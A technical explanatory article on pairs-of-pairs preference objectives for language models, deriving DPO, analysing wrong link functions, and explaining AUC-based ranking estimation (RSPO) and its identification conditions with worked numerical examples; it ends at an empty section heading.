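# Pairs-of-pairs preference objectives: training language models by ranking comparisons against each other

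## Preference training and the assumed link between reward and choice

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, and developers adjust it to give answers closer to what people, or other models standing in for them, judge to be better. The training data is a set of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response the annotator preferred.

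A preference label records which of two responses an annotator chose, but not how clear the choice was. To train a model on these labels, most methods assume a formula, usually the logistic curve, that turns the difference in quality between two responses into the probability that an annotator picks the first. Pairs-of-pairs objectives drop this assumption and train the model on how whole comparisons rank against one another. The main paper on them, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025), from Cornell University and Netflix, treats the formula as unknown. The benefit is easiest to see by starting with the standard method, which uses the formula in one identifiable step.

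### Reward, reference policy and KL budget

A language model is a policy π that gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The reward r(x,y) is a hidden number for how good the response is, and it is supposed to explain the annotators' choices. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training.

Developers train the model to increase reward while keeping it close to the reference policy. They keep it close because their reward estimate is reliable only for text like the reference policy's, and because a model trained to maximise reward without limit tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from the trained policy. The KL budget is the largest divergence, averaged over prompts, that they permit.

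One can either impose the limit directly or subtract from the reward a penalty of β times the divergence and tune β. Kallus proves that whenever a policy that always chose the highest-reward response would exceed the limit, some positive β yields exactly the policy that is optimal under that limit.

The older method of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces both stages with one classification loss. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

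### Deriving DPO

For a single prompt, the task is to choose π so as to maximise the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β. The useful move is to fold the reward into the denominator of the logarithm. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r(x,y)/β) and let Z(x) be the total of these products over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution:

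π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of this distribution, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence of π from π_opt, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are equal. The optimal policy is therefore π_opt, the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. The reweighting is strong when β is small and barely changes the reference policy when β is large.

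This result predates DPO, and it is awkward to use as it stands, because Z(x) runs over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation the other way round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and it vanishes, which leaves

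r(x,y1) − r(x,y0) = β · t(x,y1,y0),

where t is the log ratio of policy to reference for y1 minus the same log ratio for y0. This t is the index of the policy. Any policy has one, optimal or not, and computing it takes only the probabilities that the two models assign to the two responses.

Up to here the derivation contains no annotators. It is algebra about an optimisation problem, and it holds for any reward whatever. The annotators enter at the last step, through the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring y1 equal to σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y0)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) the logistic function. Put β times the index in place of the reward difference and the model gives a probability for every label in the data. Maximum likelihood then picks the policy that minimises the sum over comparisons of

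−log σ(β s_i) = log(1 + exp(−β s_i)).

Here s_i is the margin of comparison i, meaning the index with the preferred response placed first. It is positive when the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other response, measured against the reference policy.

The choice of the logistic curve also determines how much each comparison counts in training. In the gradient, comparison i has a weight of β · σ(−β s_i). This weight is half its maximum when the margin is zero, close to zero when the policy already gets the comparison right by a wide margin, and close to its maximum when the policy gets the comparison badly wrong.

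### The link function

The general form of the last step is

probability that y1 wins = Φ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y0)),

where Φ is the link function, an increasing function that turns a reward difference into a preference probability. DPO sets Φ = σ. That is the only place where it needs an assumption about how people choose, and the assumption is a strong one. Under the logistic link a reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Read backwards, the curve converts every observed percentage into an exact reward difference.

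A link can be interpreted as a model of noise in an annotator's judgments. Suppose an annotator sees each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. The link is then the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms. The link is logistic if that difference follows a logistic distribution and probit if it follows a normal distribution. The derivation of DPO gives no reason to expect one over the other, and whether real annotators come close to either is an empirical question.

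### Leaving the link unknown

Kallus keeps the reward, the budget and the idea that choices depend on reward differences, and drops the known curve. Φ may be any cumulative distribution function. The algebra above still goes through, since it never used Φ, and inserting the index of the optimal policy gives

probability that y1 wins = Φ(β · t(x,y1,y0)) = Ψ(t(x,y1,y0)), with Ψ(u) = Φ(βu).

In this expression, the prompt and the two responses affect the probability only through one number, the index. Econometricians call this a single-index model and have studied versions with unknown links since the 1980s. The link also absorbs β. A link twice as steep with half the β predicts exactly the same labels, so no number of comparisons could separate the two. DPO avoids this problem because its fixed curve defines the unit in which reward is measured.

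The reduction has conditions. The budget must bind. The optimal policy must also belong to the class of policies that training searches, an assumption known as realizability. When it fails, Kallus notes, the preference probabilities still have the single-index form, but no policy in the class has the right index, and his theorems do not cover that case. (They do cover other measures of distance from the reference policy, with a different formula for the index.)

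The method does not assume a shape for the link Ψ, but it does assume that the same link applies to every prompt and every pair of responses. It therefore also assumes that the noise in annotators' labels does not depend on the content. If annotators labeled arithmetic consistently and poetry erratically, a reward difference of 1 would correspond to different choice probabilities in the two domains, and a single Ψ could not describe both.

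### What has to be learned, and how to set the scale

A given KL budget determines everything that β would have determined, so losing β is not a serious problem.

Adding an amount to the reward that depends on the prompt but not on the response leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator of π_opt and Z(x), and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues also use this fact. The added amount changes the reward of every response to a prompt equally, so it gives no information about which response is better. Doubling all rewards also leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the divergence budget is fixed. At a fixed β, doubling the rewards would make the optimal policy sharper and increase its divergence. To stay within the budget, β must double too, which keeps r/β the same.

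The reward still has to be learned, but only up to a separate shift for each prompt and one positive scale shared by all prompts. The scale must be shared because the budget is an average over prompts, and the optimal policy uses more of it on prompts where rewards differ more. The relative spacing of rewards also has to be learned. If three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 3, then 0, 2 and 6 would work equally well, and so would 5, 6 and 8. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 would not, even though the order is the same.

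After training, the policy π_θ has an index of arbitrary scale, and Kallus sets the scale in a separate step. For a temperature τ, define a rescaled policy whose probabilities are proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1 − 1/τ) · π_θ(y|x)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1, the rescaled policy is the trained policy. As τ grows, it moves towards the reference policy, and below 1 it moves further from the reference than the trained policy did. Its index is the trained index divided by τ, so the ratios between reward differences do not change. To choose τ, one computes the rescaled policy's average divergence from the reference on a set of held-out prompts and searches for the value at which this average equals the budget. The search is over one number and needs no preference labels. The error it adds to the policy shrinks at roughly the rate 1/√m for m prompts.

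The formula applies to whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Kallus therefore approximates the rescaled policy by mixing the two models' next-token scores, with weight 1 − 1/τ on the reference and 1/τ on the trained model. This ignores the total probability the mixture would assign to all continuations of each candidate token. The approximation is good when that total varies little between plausible tokens, as expected when the trained model has stayed close to the reference. Generating text this way requires running both models. An alternative is to search only among policies that already meet the budget. This returns an ordinary model, but the calibration error then depends on the complexity of the whole policy class rather than on a search over a single number.

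DPO users normally work in the opposite order, choosing β before training (Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation). Lambert says this choice fixes the distance from the reference policy. That holds only if the fitted rewards are in the right units, which come from the logistic link. Rescaling a DPO model afterwards would correct an error in the scale of the rewards but not in their relative spacing.

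### A wrong link, worked through

Take one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 0, 1 and 3. Let the true link be

Φ(u) = ½ σ(4(u − 1.5)) + ½ σ(4(u + 1.5)).

This curve comes from synthetic experiments by Kallus, not from annotator data. He varies the shift from 0, where the link is logistic, to 1.5, and this curve uses 1.5, the most distorted case he tried. Annotators would still produce it if they favoured whichever response they saw first by 1.5 units of reward and the display order were random. The display order then mostly decides the label when the true difference in reward is well below 1.5, and the reward mostly decides it when the difference is well above 1.5. The curve is therefore nearly flat around zero and rises steeply near 1.5.

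Suppose the data contain the three possible comparisons equally often and in unlimited number, and the policy class is unrestricted. DPO then fits two numbers, the step from A to B and the step from B to C. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and solving the resulting equations gives steps of 0.338 and 3.306.

| Comparison | True reward difference | True win probability | True log-odds | Difference fitted by DPO | Win probability fitted by DPO |
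|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 1 | 0.560 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.584 |
| C against B | 2 | 0.940 | 2.76 | 3.31 | 0.965 |
| C against A | 3 | 0.999 | 6.69 | 3.64 | 0.975 |

The true steps are in the ratio 1 to 2, but the fitted steps are in the ratio 1 to 9.8. This is because B beats A only 56% of the time, and on the logistic curve a win rate that close to 50% must correspond to a near tie in reward. DPO still ranks the responses correctly, and its fitted probabilities are all within about 0.025 of the true ones, so a developer who checked only how well the model predicted labels would notice little wrong.

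More data would not help, since the calculation already uses the exact probabilities, and neither would a larger model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why in general terms in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Under a logistic link, the log-odds of a preference equal a difference of rewards, so the log-odds of B over A plus those of C over B must equal those of C over A. In the example, the two smaller log-odds sum to 3.00 but the third is 6.69, so no assignment of rewards to the three responses can produce all three. Wills and colleagues measure this failure by the average squared gap over random triples of responses, and show that it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Under some boundedness conditions, a gap above zero gives DPO's excess loss a positive lower bound that a larger network cannot remove.

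When an exact fit is impossible, the fitted rewards depend on which comparisons the data contain. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes DPO as a projection. From the rewards that the policy class can express, DPO picks those whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each comparison by its frequency. The same weighting applies here, so the fitted steps can change even when the annotators and the true rewards stay the same. Without the comparisons of C with A, the steps become 0.24 and 2.76. If the comparisons of B with A are left out instead, they become 3.94 and 2.76, which puts B closer to C than to A.

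Gopalan and colleagues study a different kind of misspecification, in which the logistic link is correct but the policy class is too narrow to express the true reward. This can do more damage than a wrong link. In their example, the responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, the policy has a single adjustable parameter, and most of the data compare the responses worth 2 and 1. DPO then lowers the probability of the best response and ends with a lower average reward than the untrained policy. The failure is less obvious in the three-response example with a wrong link and an unrestricted policy.

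How much the wrong spacing hurts performance depends on the reference policy. The table below compares the optimal policy, which uses the true rewards 0, 1 and 3, with the DPO policy, which uses the fitted steps from the balanced data. Both are rescaled to have a KL divergence of exactly 0.2 from the reference policy. The reference policy produces the three responses equally often in the upper half of the table and almost never produces C in the lower half.

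| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.33 |
| Optimal | 13.7% | 22.9% | 63.4% | 2.13 |
| DPO, rescaled | 16.7% | 19.0% | 64.3% | 2.12 |
| Reference, C rare | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 25.9% | 65.6% | 8.5% | 0.91 |
| DPO, rescaled | 38.5% | 49.6% | 11.9% | 0.85 |

With a uniform reference, DPO loses less than 2% of the improvement that the KL budget allows. It nearly erases the distinction between A and B, but most of the available gain comes from moving probability to C, which it does. When C is rare, DPO loses about 15% of the achievable improvement, even with unlimited data and every response ranked correctly. Raising the probability of a 1% response requires a large KL divergence, so the optimal policy uses much of its budget on the easier improvement of answering B instead of A. The DPO policy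 has fitted A and B as almost equal, so it leaves B's probability where it was and uses the budget to raise C.

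## Ranking one comparison against another

When the link is unknown, an index of 2 can't be converted to a probability, but the order of the indices is still informative. Any increasing link, including the logistic curve, the probit curve and the distorted curve of the three-response example, gives a comparison with index 2 a higher probability of label 1 than a comparison with index 0.5. A training objective that uses only this order therefore doesn't require knowing the link.

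The label is 1 if the annotator preferred y1 and 0 if they preferred y0. Which response is called y1 is arbitrary, and Kallus assumes that both orders appear equally often in the data.

### The AUC of a policy

Draw one comparison at random from those with label 1 and another from those with label 0. The two will usually come from different prompts. The AUC of a policy is the probability that its index is higher for the comparison with label 1, where a tie counts as half a success. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", after a plot that statisticians use to judge classifiers.) With n1 comparisons of label 1 and n0 of label 0, the estimate from data is

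AUC = (1/(n1·n0)) Σ φ(t_j − t_i),

where the sum runs over every j with label 1 and every i with label 0, and φ(u) is 1 for positive u, ½ for zero and 0 for negative u.

A constant index, which ties all comparisons, has an AUC of 0.5. An index that ranks every comparison with label 1 above every comparison with label 0 has an AUC of 1. Reversing the sign of an index turns an AUC of 0.7 into 0.3, so the objective distinguishes a policy from its opposite.

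Doubling or cubing every index changes no term in the sum. Neither does replacing each index t with the probability Ψ(t), because when Ψ is strictly increasing, Ψ(t_j) exceeds Ψ(t_i) exactly when t_j exceeds t_i. The true index and the true preference probabilities therefore have the same AUC under any such link, and one can compute the AUC of any policy without knowing which link is right.

The two comparisons can come from different prompts, which matters because the rewards need one scale shared by all prompts. If the objective ranked comparisons only against others from the same prompt, doubling all the indices for that prompt would not change the score. With ranking across prompts, the score would change because the doubled indices would overtake some of those from other prompts.

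### Using every comparison in both roles

The formula above depends on the order in which each comparison's responses are listed. For example, if three comparisons have margins 2, 1 and −1.5 and labels 1, 0 and 0, their indices are 2, −1 and 1.5. The comparison with label 1 ranks highest, so the AUC is 1. If the second comparison's responses are listed in the opposite order, its label becomes 1 and the indices become 2, 1 and 1.5. The AUC falls to ½, although neither the policy nor any annotator's choice has changed.

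A symmetric version avoids this. Swapping the two responses in a comparison reverses the sign of the index and turns label 1 into label 0. The swapped record describes the same choice, and it fits the same model as long as swapping also flips the probability:

Ψ(−u) = 1 − Ψ(u).

The logistic, probit and distorted links all have this property.

Each comparison can therefore appear in two ways. With the preferred response as y1, it has label 1 and index s_i. With the preferred response as y0, it has label 0 and index −s_i. Put comparison i in the label-1 role and comparison j in the label-0 role. The policy orders them correctly when s_i > −s_j, or equivalently when

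s_i + s_j > 0.

If the two exchange roles, the condition becomes s_j > −s_i, which is the same inequality. So n comparisons supply n entries with label 1 and n with label 0, and the AUC of this doubled data set is

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j φ(s_i + s_j).

The doubling adds no new labels, but it makes every pair of comparisons usable. The original formula uses only pairs with different labels, which are about half of all pairs when the labels split evenly. Kallus recommends replacing the original formula with the symmetric form.

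The flipping condition fails if, for instance, annotators favour the response they see first and the data always list that response as y1. This does little damage, because adding the swapped copies amounts to replacing the link with the average of Ψ(u) and 1 − Ψ(−u), which is increasing and satisfies the condition. The distorted link in the three-response example is such an average. The argument does require that the better response be equally likely to appear in either position.

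RSPO, short for ranking semiparametric preference optimisation, selects the policy with the highest AUC on the data:

choose θ to maximise (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j φ(s_i(θ) + s_j(θ)).

Searching over a single temperature then brings the chosen policy to the KL budget. The objective contains no link function or β, and only the policy has to be estimated.

### How the objective differs from accuracy

A more familiar score is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the policy favours the response that the annotator preferred. It counts how often s_i > 0 and ignores everything else about the margins. Suppose one policy has margins 2, 1 and −1.5 on three comparisons and another has 2, 1 and −0.5. Both get two of the three right. The sums of margins differ:

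| Comparisons added | Margins 2, 1, −1.5 | Margins 2, 1, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First with itself | 4 | 4 |
| Second with itself | 2 | 2 |
| Third with itself | −3 | −1 |
| First and second (counts twice) | 3 | 3 |
| First and third (counts twice) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second and third (counts twice) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive sums | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The sum is always positive for two comparisons that the policy gets right and never positive for two that it gets wrong. When the policy gets one right and the other wrong, the sum is positive only if the index is larger in absolute value for the one it gets right. The first policy separates the responses by 1.5 in the comparison it gets wrong but by only 1 in one that it gets right, so it loses two of the nine.

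In general, let p be the accuracy. Among the pairs with one right and one wrong comparison, let c be the share in which the right one has the larger index in absolute value. If there are no ties, the symmetric score equals

p² + 2p(1 − p)c.

An accuracy of two thirds can therefore occur with any score from 4/9 to 8/9. The entries that pair a comparison with itself reproduce plain accuracy, but they make up only n of the n² entries, or one in 5,000 for a data set of 5,000 comparisons.

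The spacing of rewards affects the AUC through c. In the three-response example, DPO trained without the comparisons of B with A fitted steps of 3.94 and 2.76 instead of the true 1 and 2. Both sets of steps rank C above B and B above A, so both give an accuracy of 83.3% on the balanced data, but the AUC is 0.931 for the true rewards and 0.846 for the DPO fit.

The gap comes entirely from pairing a B–A comparison with a C–B comparison. The larger of two unequal margins determines the sign of their sum, so the pair is correct as often as the comparison with the larger margin is. With the true rewards, that comparison is C against B, which C wins 94% of the time. With the DPO fit, it is B against A, which B wins only 56% of the time.

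In Kallus's account, accuracy compares the index only with a threshold of zero, while ranking uses the index of every other comparison as a threshold. The data therefore give information about the whole range of reward differences, not just their signs. Econometricians call maximising accuracy "maximum score" estimation, and Kallus points out that replacing its step at zero with a logistic loss gives DPO.

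Accuracy remains a sensible objective even when each comparison has its own link, provided annotators pick the better response more than half the time, whereas ranking needs a common link. Suppose annotators detect a reward difference of 1 in arithmetic 90% of the time but a difference of 2 in poetry only 65% of the time. The index with the highest AUC then ranks the arithmetic comparison above the poetry one, although the reward difference is smaller in arithmetic. After rescaling, the policy would use too much of its KL budget on arithmetic. Maximising accuracy would not solve this problem, since it would recover only which response is better in each domain, not the relative sizes of the reward differences.

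### Which indices have the highest AUC

With unlimited data, RSPO would compare policies by their exact AUC. Kallus's Proposition 2 identifies the winners. If the link is strictly increasing and never reaches 0 or 1, the true index t* has the highest AUC that any index can have. Another index t reaches the same value exactly when

t*(w) = m(t(w))

for some non-decreasing function m and almost every comparison w.

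The proof reduces the ranking of a whole data set to a bet on two comparisons. Take one comparison of C with B and one of B with A, each with the better response as y1, so that their probabilities of label 1 are 0.940 and 0.560. Suppose that exactly one of them turns out to have label 1. The chance that it is the C–B comparison is

0.940 × 0.440 / (0.940 × 0.440 + 0.060 × 0.560),

or about 92.5%. The best bet is always on the comparison with the higher probability, and any two unequal probabilities give the same conclusion. An index that orders comparisons by their probability makes the best bet on every pair at once, so no index can beat it. The true index is such an index, because the link is increasing.

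The direction of the function m matters because a maximiser can give different values to comparisons whose true indices are equal, but it can't give the same value to comparisons whose true indices differ. If three comparisons have true indices 1, 1 and 2, an index with values 0.8, 1.2 and 5 still attains the maximum. It separates the first two comparisons, but their probabilities are equal, so ranking either one higher gives the same expected credit. An index with values 1, 1 and 1 does not attain the maximum, because it ties the third comparison with the other two. Ties receive only half credit, and ranking the third comparison higher would give more in expectation.

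*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, 2008) gives a formula for how much misordered pairs lower AUC. When half the labels are 1, the shortfall in AUC is twice the average gap in probability between two randomly drawn comparisons, counting the gap as zero when the pair is in the right order. In the three-response example, the DPO fit with steps 3.94 and 2.76 misorders one ninth of the pairs, and the probability gap in each is 0.38. Twice 0.38 divided by 9 is 0.085, which is the difference between the AUCs of 0.931 and 0.846.

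Mistakes therefore carry little penalty where the link is flat. Under the distorted link, reward differences of 0 and 0.5 give preference probabilities of 0.500 and 0.509, so the penalty for ranking them in the wrong order is almost zero. Differences of 1.25 and 1.75 are equally far apart, but they give probabilities of 0.634 and 0.866, and the penalty is about 26 times as large. If the link is completely flat over some range, the labels contain no information about order within it, and the proposition does not apply because it assumes a strictly increasing link.

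More than one policy can also have the highest AUC. The steps that DPO fitted on balanced data, 0.34 and 3.31, have the wrong spacing but put the three comparisons in the right order, with B against A lowest and C against A highest, so their AUC is also 0.931. RSPO would therefore not favor the true rewards over these. Whether order alone can identify the right policy depends on how varied the reward differences in the data are.

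### Origins in econometrics and bipartite ranking

Han (1987) proposed the ranking criterion in *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model. The maximum rank correlation estimator*, for regression problems in which an outcome rises with a weighted sum of observed characteristics, but the function relating them and the distribution of the noise are unknown. The estimator chooses the weights that maximise the number of pairs of observations in which the one with the larger outcome also has the larger weighted sum. Shin and Todorov (2020), in *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, list yes-or-no choices, censored outcomes and survival times among the cases it covers. If the outcome is 0 or 1, only pairs with one of each can count, and the criterion is AUC multiplied by a constant, apart from the treatment of ties.

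According to Shin and Todorov, the maximum rank correlation estimator is appealing partly because it doesn't require estimating the unknown function, so there is no need to choose how much to smooth that estimate. *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* (Sherman, 1993) provided the large-sample theory that lets economists calculate standard errors for the weights.

The criterion is hard to maximise, as a four-observation example from Shin and Todorov shows. Each observation has two characteristics, and its index is the first plus b times the second, with b between −5 and 5. The one observation with outcome 1 has characteristics (0, 2), and the three with outcome 0 have (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 2). The score counts how many of the outcome-0 observations have a lower index than the outcome-1 observation, whose index is 2b. This index exceeds 1 when b is above ½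 and exceeds 1 + b when b is above 1, but it can never exceed 0.5 + 2b. The score therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at b = ½ and from 1 to 2 at b = 1. It is flat everywhere else, so a gradient method has no slope to follow, and every b above 1 is equally good.

Shin and Todorov find the exact maximum by giving each pair of observations a yes-or-no variable and using an integer-programming solver. With 5,000 comparisons split evenly between the two labels, this would take 6.25 million variables. Their formulation also requires an index that is linear in the unknown weights, and a language model's index is not. Exact RSPO is therefore a theoretical target, and PoP-DPO trains on a smooth loss instead.

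Computer scientists reached the same criterion through bipartite ranking, where the task is to learn from items labelled good or bad, such as relevant and irrelevant documents, and score new items so that good ones rank above bad ones. Clémençon and colleagues proved that the best scores are the strictly increasing transformations of the probability of a good label, and that maximising AUC is the same as minimising the share of misordered pairs. RSPO is bipartite ranking in which the items are comparisons. Unlike the items in most ranking problems, every comparison has a mirror image, because swapping its two responses reverses its label. Reversing a loan record cannot turn a borrower who repaid into one who defaulted, so the form with s_i + s_j has no counterpart in credit scoring.

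Kallus's larger change is to use the ranking to find a policy, whereas Han's method estimates coefficients. Shin and Todorov use Han's method to study which women take paid work. There, the weight on each characteristic is itself a result, and the theory has to assume that only one set of weights fits the data. This assumption would be implausible and unnecessary for a language model, because different settings of the network's parameters can produce the same policy, and developers care about the policy. Kallus therefore requires only that indices ordering comparisons in the same way lead to the same policy once rescaled to the KL budget. His error bounds likewise measure the distance from the learned policy to the optimal one, not the error in any parameter.

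*A Nonparametric Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* had already applied Han's criterion to a flexible index, searching over a set of functions instead of a list of coefficients. It restricted the search to functions that are increasing, concave and homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. Homogeneity removes most of the ambiguity that ranking leaves, because transforming such a function in any way other than multiplying it by a constant breaks this property. A policy's index satisfies no such condition on its inputs, but it is additive, in that the index of C against A must equal the index of C against B plus that of B against A. Kallus uses this additivity to recover the spacing of rewards from their order.

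## When the order of comparisons determines the right policy

If a policy's index t has the highest possible AUC, the true index t* equals m(t) for some non-decreasing function m. This function may stretch some parts of the scale more than others. Rescaling the policy to the KL budget corrects only a constant factor, so RSPO finds the optimal policy only if every m that could relate the two indices is multiplication by a constant.

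Kallus states this as Assumption 4. Whenever t* = m(t) for some policy in the class, the log ratio of the optimal policy to the reference must equal a constant a ≥ 0 times the same log ratio for that policy, plus a shift that depends only on the prompt. A binding budget rules out a = 0, which would make the optimal policy equal to the reference. Theorem 3 gives conditions under which the assumption holds, and its proof uses the fact that index differences add.

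### Why adding differences fixes the spacing

Take three responses to one prompt. Let the candidate policy have an index of u for the first against the second and v for the second against the third. Its index for the first against the third is then u + v. The true indices of these three comparisons are m(u), m(v) and m(u + v), and they have to add up in the same way:

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Cubing, for example, preserves order but does not satisfy the equation. If the candidate's indices were 1, 2 and 3, their cubes would be 1, 8 and 27, and 1 + 8 is not 27 even though 1 + 2 = 3.

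The function m must be linear. Applying the equation repeatedly gives m(Nv) = N·m(v), and so m(v/N) = m(v)/N. The value of m at any rational multiple of v is therefore the same multiple of m(v). Because m never decreases, its values at the rational multiples just above and below any other point fix its value there too. Hence m(u) = au. The same m applies to comparisons from every prompt, so a is also the same for every prompt, which provides the shared scale that the KL budget requires.

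The argument needs enough chains of three responses. Theorem 3 requires some prompt to have three responses whose successive indices are u and v, and the data distribution to include all three comparisons among them. This must hold for each policy in the class, every value u in the range of that policy's index, and every small v that keeps u + v in that range. Small values of v are enough because a large step is a sum of small ones.

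Suppose annotators prefer B to A, C to B and D to C equally often. Under any strictly increasing link, these three steps in reward are equal, so D is exactly three times as far above A as B is. The choice rates show only which steps are equal, but adding equal steps together gives the relative sizes of larger reward differences.

### What a few responses leave open

With only three responses, the order of the comparisons constrains the spacing between responses only loosely. If responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 3, a policy ranks the comparisons correctly whenever its step from B to C is larger than its step from A to B. The ratio of the second step to the first can therefore be anything above 1, which is why the DPO fit, with a ratio of 9.8, tied with the true ratio of 2.

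The ambiguity can lead to a worse policy. With the reference policy that almost never produces C and a KL budget of 0.2, the policy for a ratio close to 1 misses about 5% of the achievable improvement in reward. The policy for a very large ratio, which treats A and B as nearly tied, misses about 28%. RSPO does not favor the optimal policy over either of these, even with unlimited data.

One more response can narrow the range considerably. Let D have a reward of 1.9, so that the gaps between neighbours are 1 from A to B, 0.9 from B to D and 1.1 from D to C. A policy with the highest AUC must now satisfy two further conditions:

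- The step from B to D is smaller than the step from A to B, because 0.9 is less than 1.
- The step from D to C is smaller than the step from A to D, because 1.1 is less than 1.9.

The step from A to D is the sum of the steps from A to B and from B to D, so it is less than twice the step from A to B. The whole step from B to C is therefore less than three times the step from A to B. The ratio now lies between 1 and 3. If the reference policy produces D so rarely that D barely affects the averages, the worst possible loss falls from 28% to 5%.

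Adding responses with closely spaced rewards narrows the possible range of the ratio. Suppose 31 responses have rewards 0, 0.1, 0.2, up to 3, and the data include every comparison among them. Every span of eleven steps must have a larger index than every span of ten, so two spans of ten steps can't differ by much more than a single step. These inequalities confine the ratio to between 1.6 and 2.4. With steps of 0.01, it lies between 1.96 and 2.04. Individual steps can still be uneven, because AUC does not penalise a policy for separating comparisons whose true indices are equal, but the errors largely cancel over long spans.

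No finite set of prompts and responses can meet the conditions of Theorem 3, because the theorem requires chains at every index value in an interval and a finite set produces only finitely many values. Kallus assumes a finite set of responses, so the range of values has to come from a continuum of prompts. But prompts are strings of text, which don't form a continuum, so the theorem is best read as describing a limit that large and varied data can approach.

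Actual samples also tend to contain few complete chains. In Kallus's language-model experiment, each of the 5,000 prompts has two responses and one label, so no prompt has a complete chain. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the distribution behind the sample. The additivity comes from the policy, because its index is a difference of two log ratios for any two responses, whether or not an annotator compared them. But the network has to estimate a single response's reward from labels on similar responses to other prompts. A policy that fits each prompt separately could rank such a sample perfectly without learning anything about spacing.

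Kallus also describes a way to justify Assumption 4 without chains. Suppose all the candidate indices have the same continuous distribution of values over the data, apart from a scale factor. An increasing function that stretched one part of the scale more than another would change the shape of that distribution, so any two candidates that rank comparisons alike must be multiples of each other. But ordinary fine-tuning does not fix the distribution of the index, so chains are the more natural justification for a language model.

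### One link for all prompts and annotators

Both routes assume a common link, so neither guarantees the right policy when annotators judge arithmetic more consistently than poetry. Suppose a difference of u gives a preference probability of σ(3u) in arithmetic and σ(u/2) in poetry. An arithmetic difference of 1 then has a preference probability of σ(3) = 0.95, while a poetry difference of 2 has one of σ(1) = 0.73, so ranking places the smaller difference above the larger.

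This error persists with more data. If both domains have enough varied comparisons, the chain argument still holds within each, and ranking comparisons across domains aligns their probabilities. RSPO then recovers the arithmetic rewards multiplied by 3 and the poetry rewards multiplied by ½, up to a common scale. DPO learns the same rewards because they fit a single logistic link exactly.

The table shows the consequence when half the prompts are arithmetic and half are poetry. Each prompt has two responses, which the reference policy produces equally often. The rewards are 0 and 1 in arithmetic and 0 and 2 in poetry, and both trained policies have an average KL divergence of 0.2.

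| Policy | Better arithmetic answer | Better poem | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.75 |
| Optimal | 71.9% | 86.7% | 1.23 |
| RSPO or DPO, rescaled | 88.9% | 66.6% | 1.11 |

The trained policy spends most of its budget on arithmetic, where annotators are consistent, and gives up about 24% of the achievable improvement.

A developer can't detect this problem from preference labels alone. Arithmetic rewards of 0 and 1 with link σ(3u) produce the same label probabilities as rewards of 0 and 3 with link σ(u), so annotators who judge arithmetic more carefully look the same as annotators who care more about getting it right. Assuming a common link therefore partly defines when reward differences in two domains are equal. Checking that assumption would require another measure of how much the differences matter.

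One can test the assumption with labels from a single prompt. If A beats B at least as often as C beats D, a common link implies that r(A) − r(B) is at least r(C) − r(D). Rearranging gives r(A) − r(C) at least as large as r(B) − r(D), so A must beat C at least as often as B beats D. Choice theorists call this the quadruple condition. If the labels clearly violate it, no single increasing link and set of rewards can explain the choices for that prompt. The arithmetic and poetry example passes the test for every prompt because the link changes only between domains.

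Differences between annotators matter less if they are only in noise. If a random half of the annotators use σ(3u) and the other half σ(u/2), where u is the reward difference, the pooled preference probability is the average of the two curves, which is still a single increasing function of u. The pooled probability may not be a single function of u when annotators are assigned by content, for instance when specialists label the mathematics and everyone else labels the poetry.

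Disagreement about the rewards themselves is harder to accommodate. In Kallus's interpretation of the model, each person's valuation of a response varies around a common mean, and the variation does not depend on the prompt or the responses. Suppose instead that, under a logistic link, half the annotators value one response 3 higher than the other and half value it 1 lower. The mean difference is 1, and the pooled preference probability is the average of 0.95 and 0.27, or 0.61. If everyone valued the response 1 higher, the probability would be 0.73. Ranking would therefore score the contested response as a smaller improvement, although the mean differences are equal. How often annotators disagree in this way is an empirical question.

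### Learning only the signs

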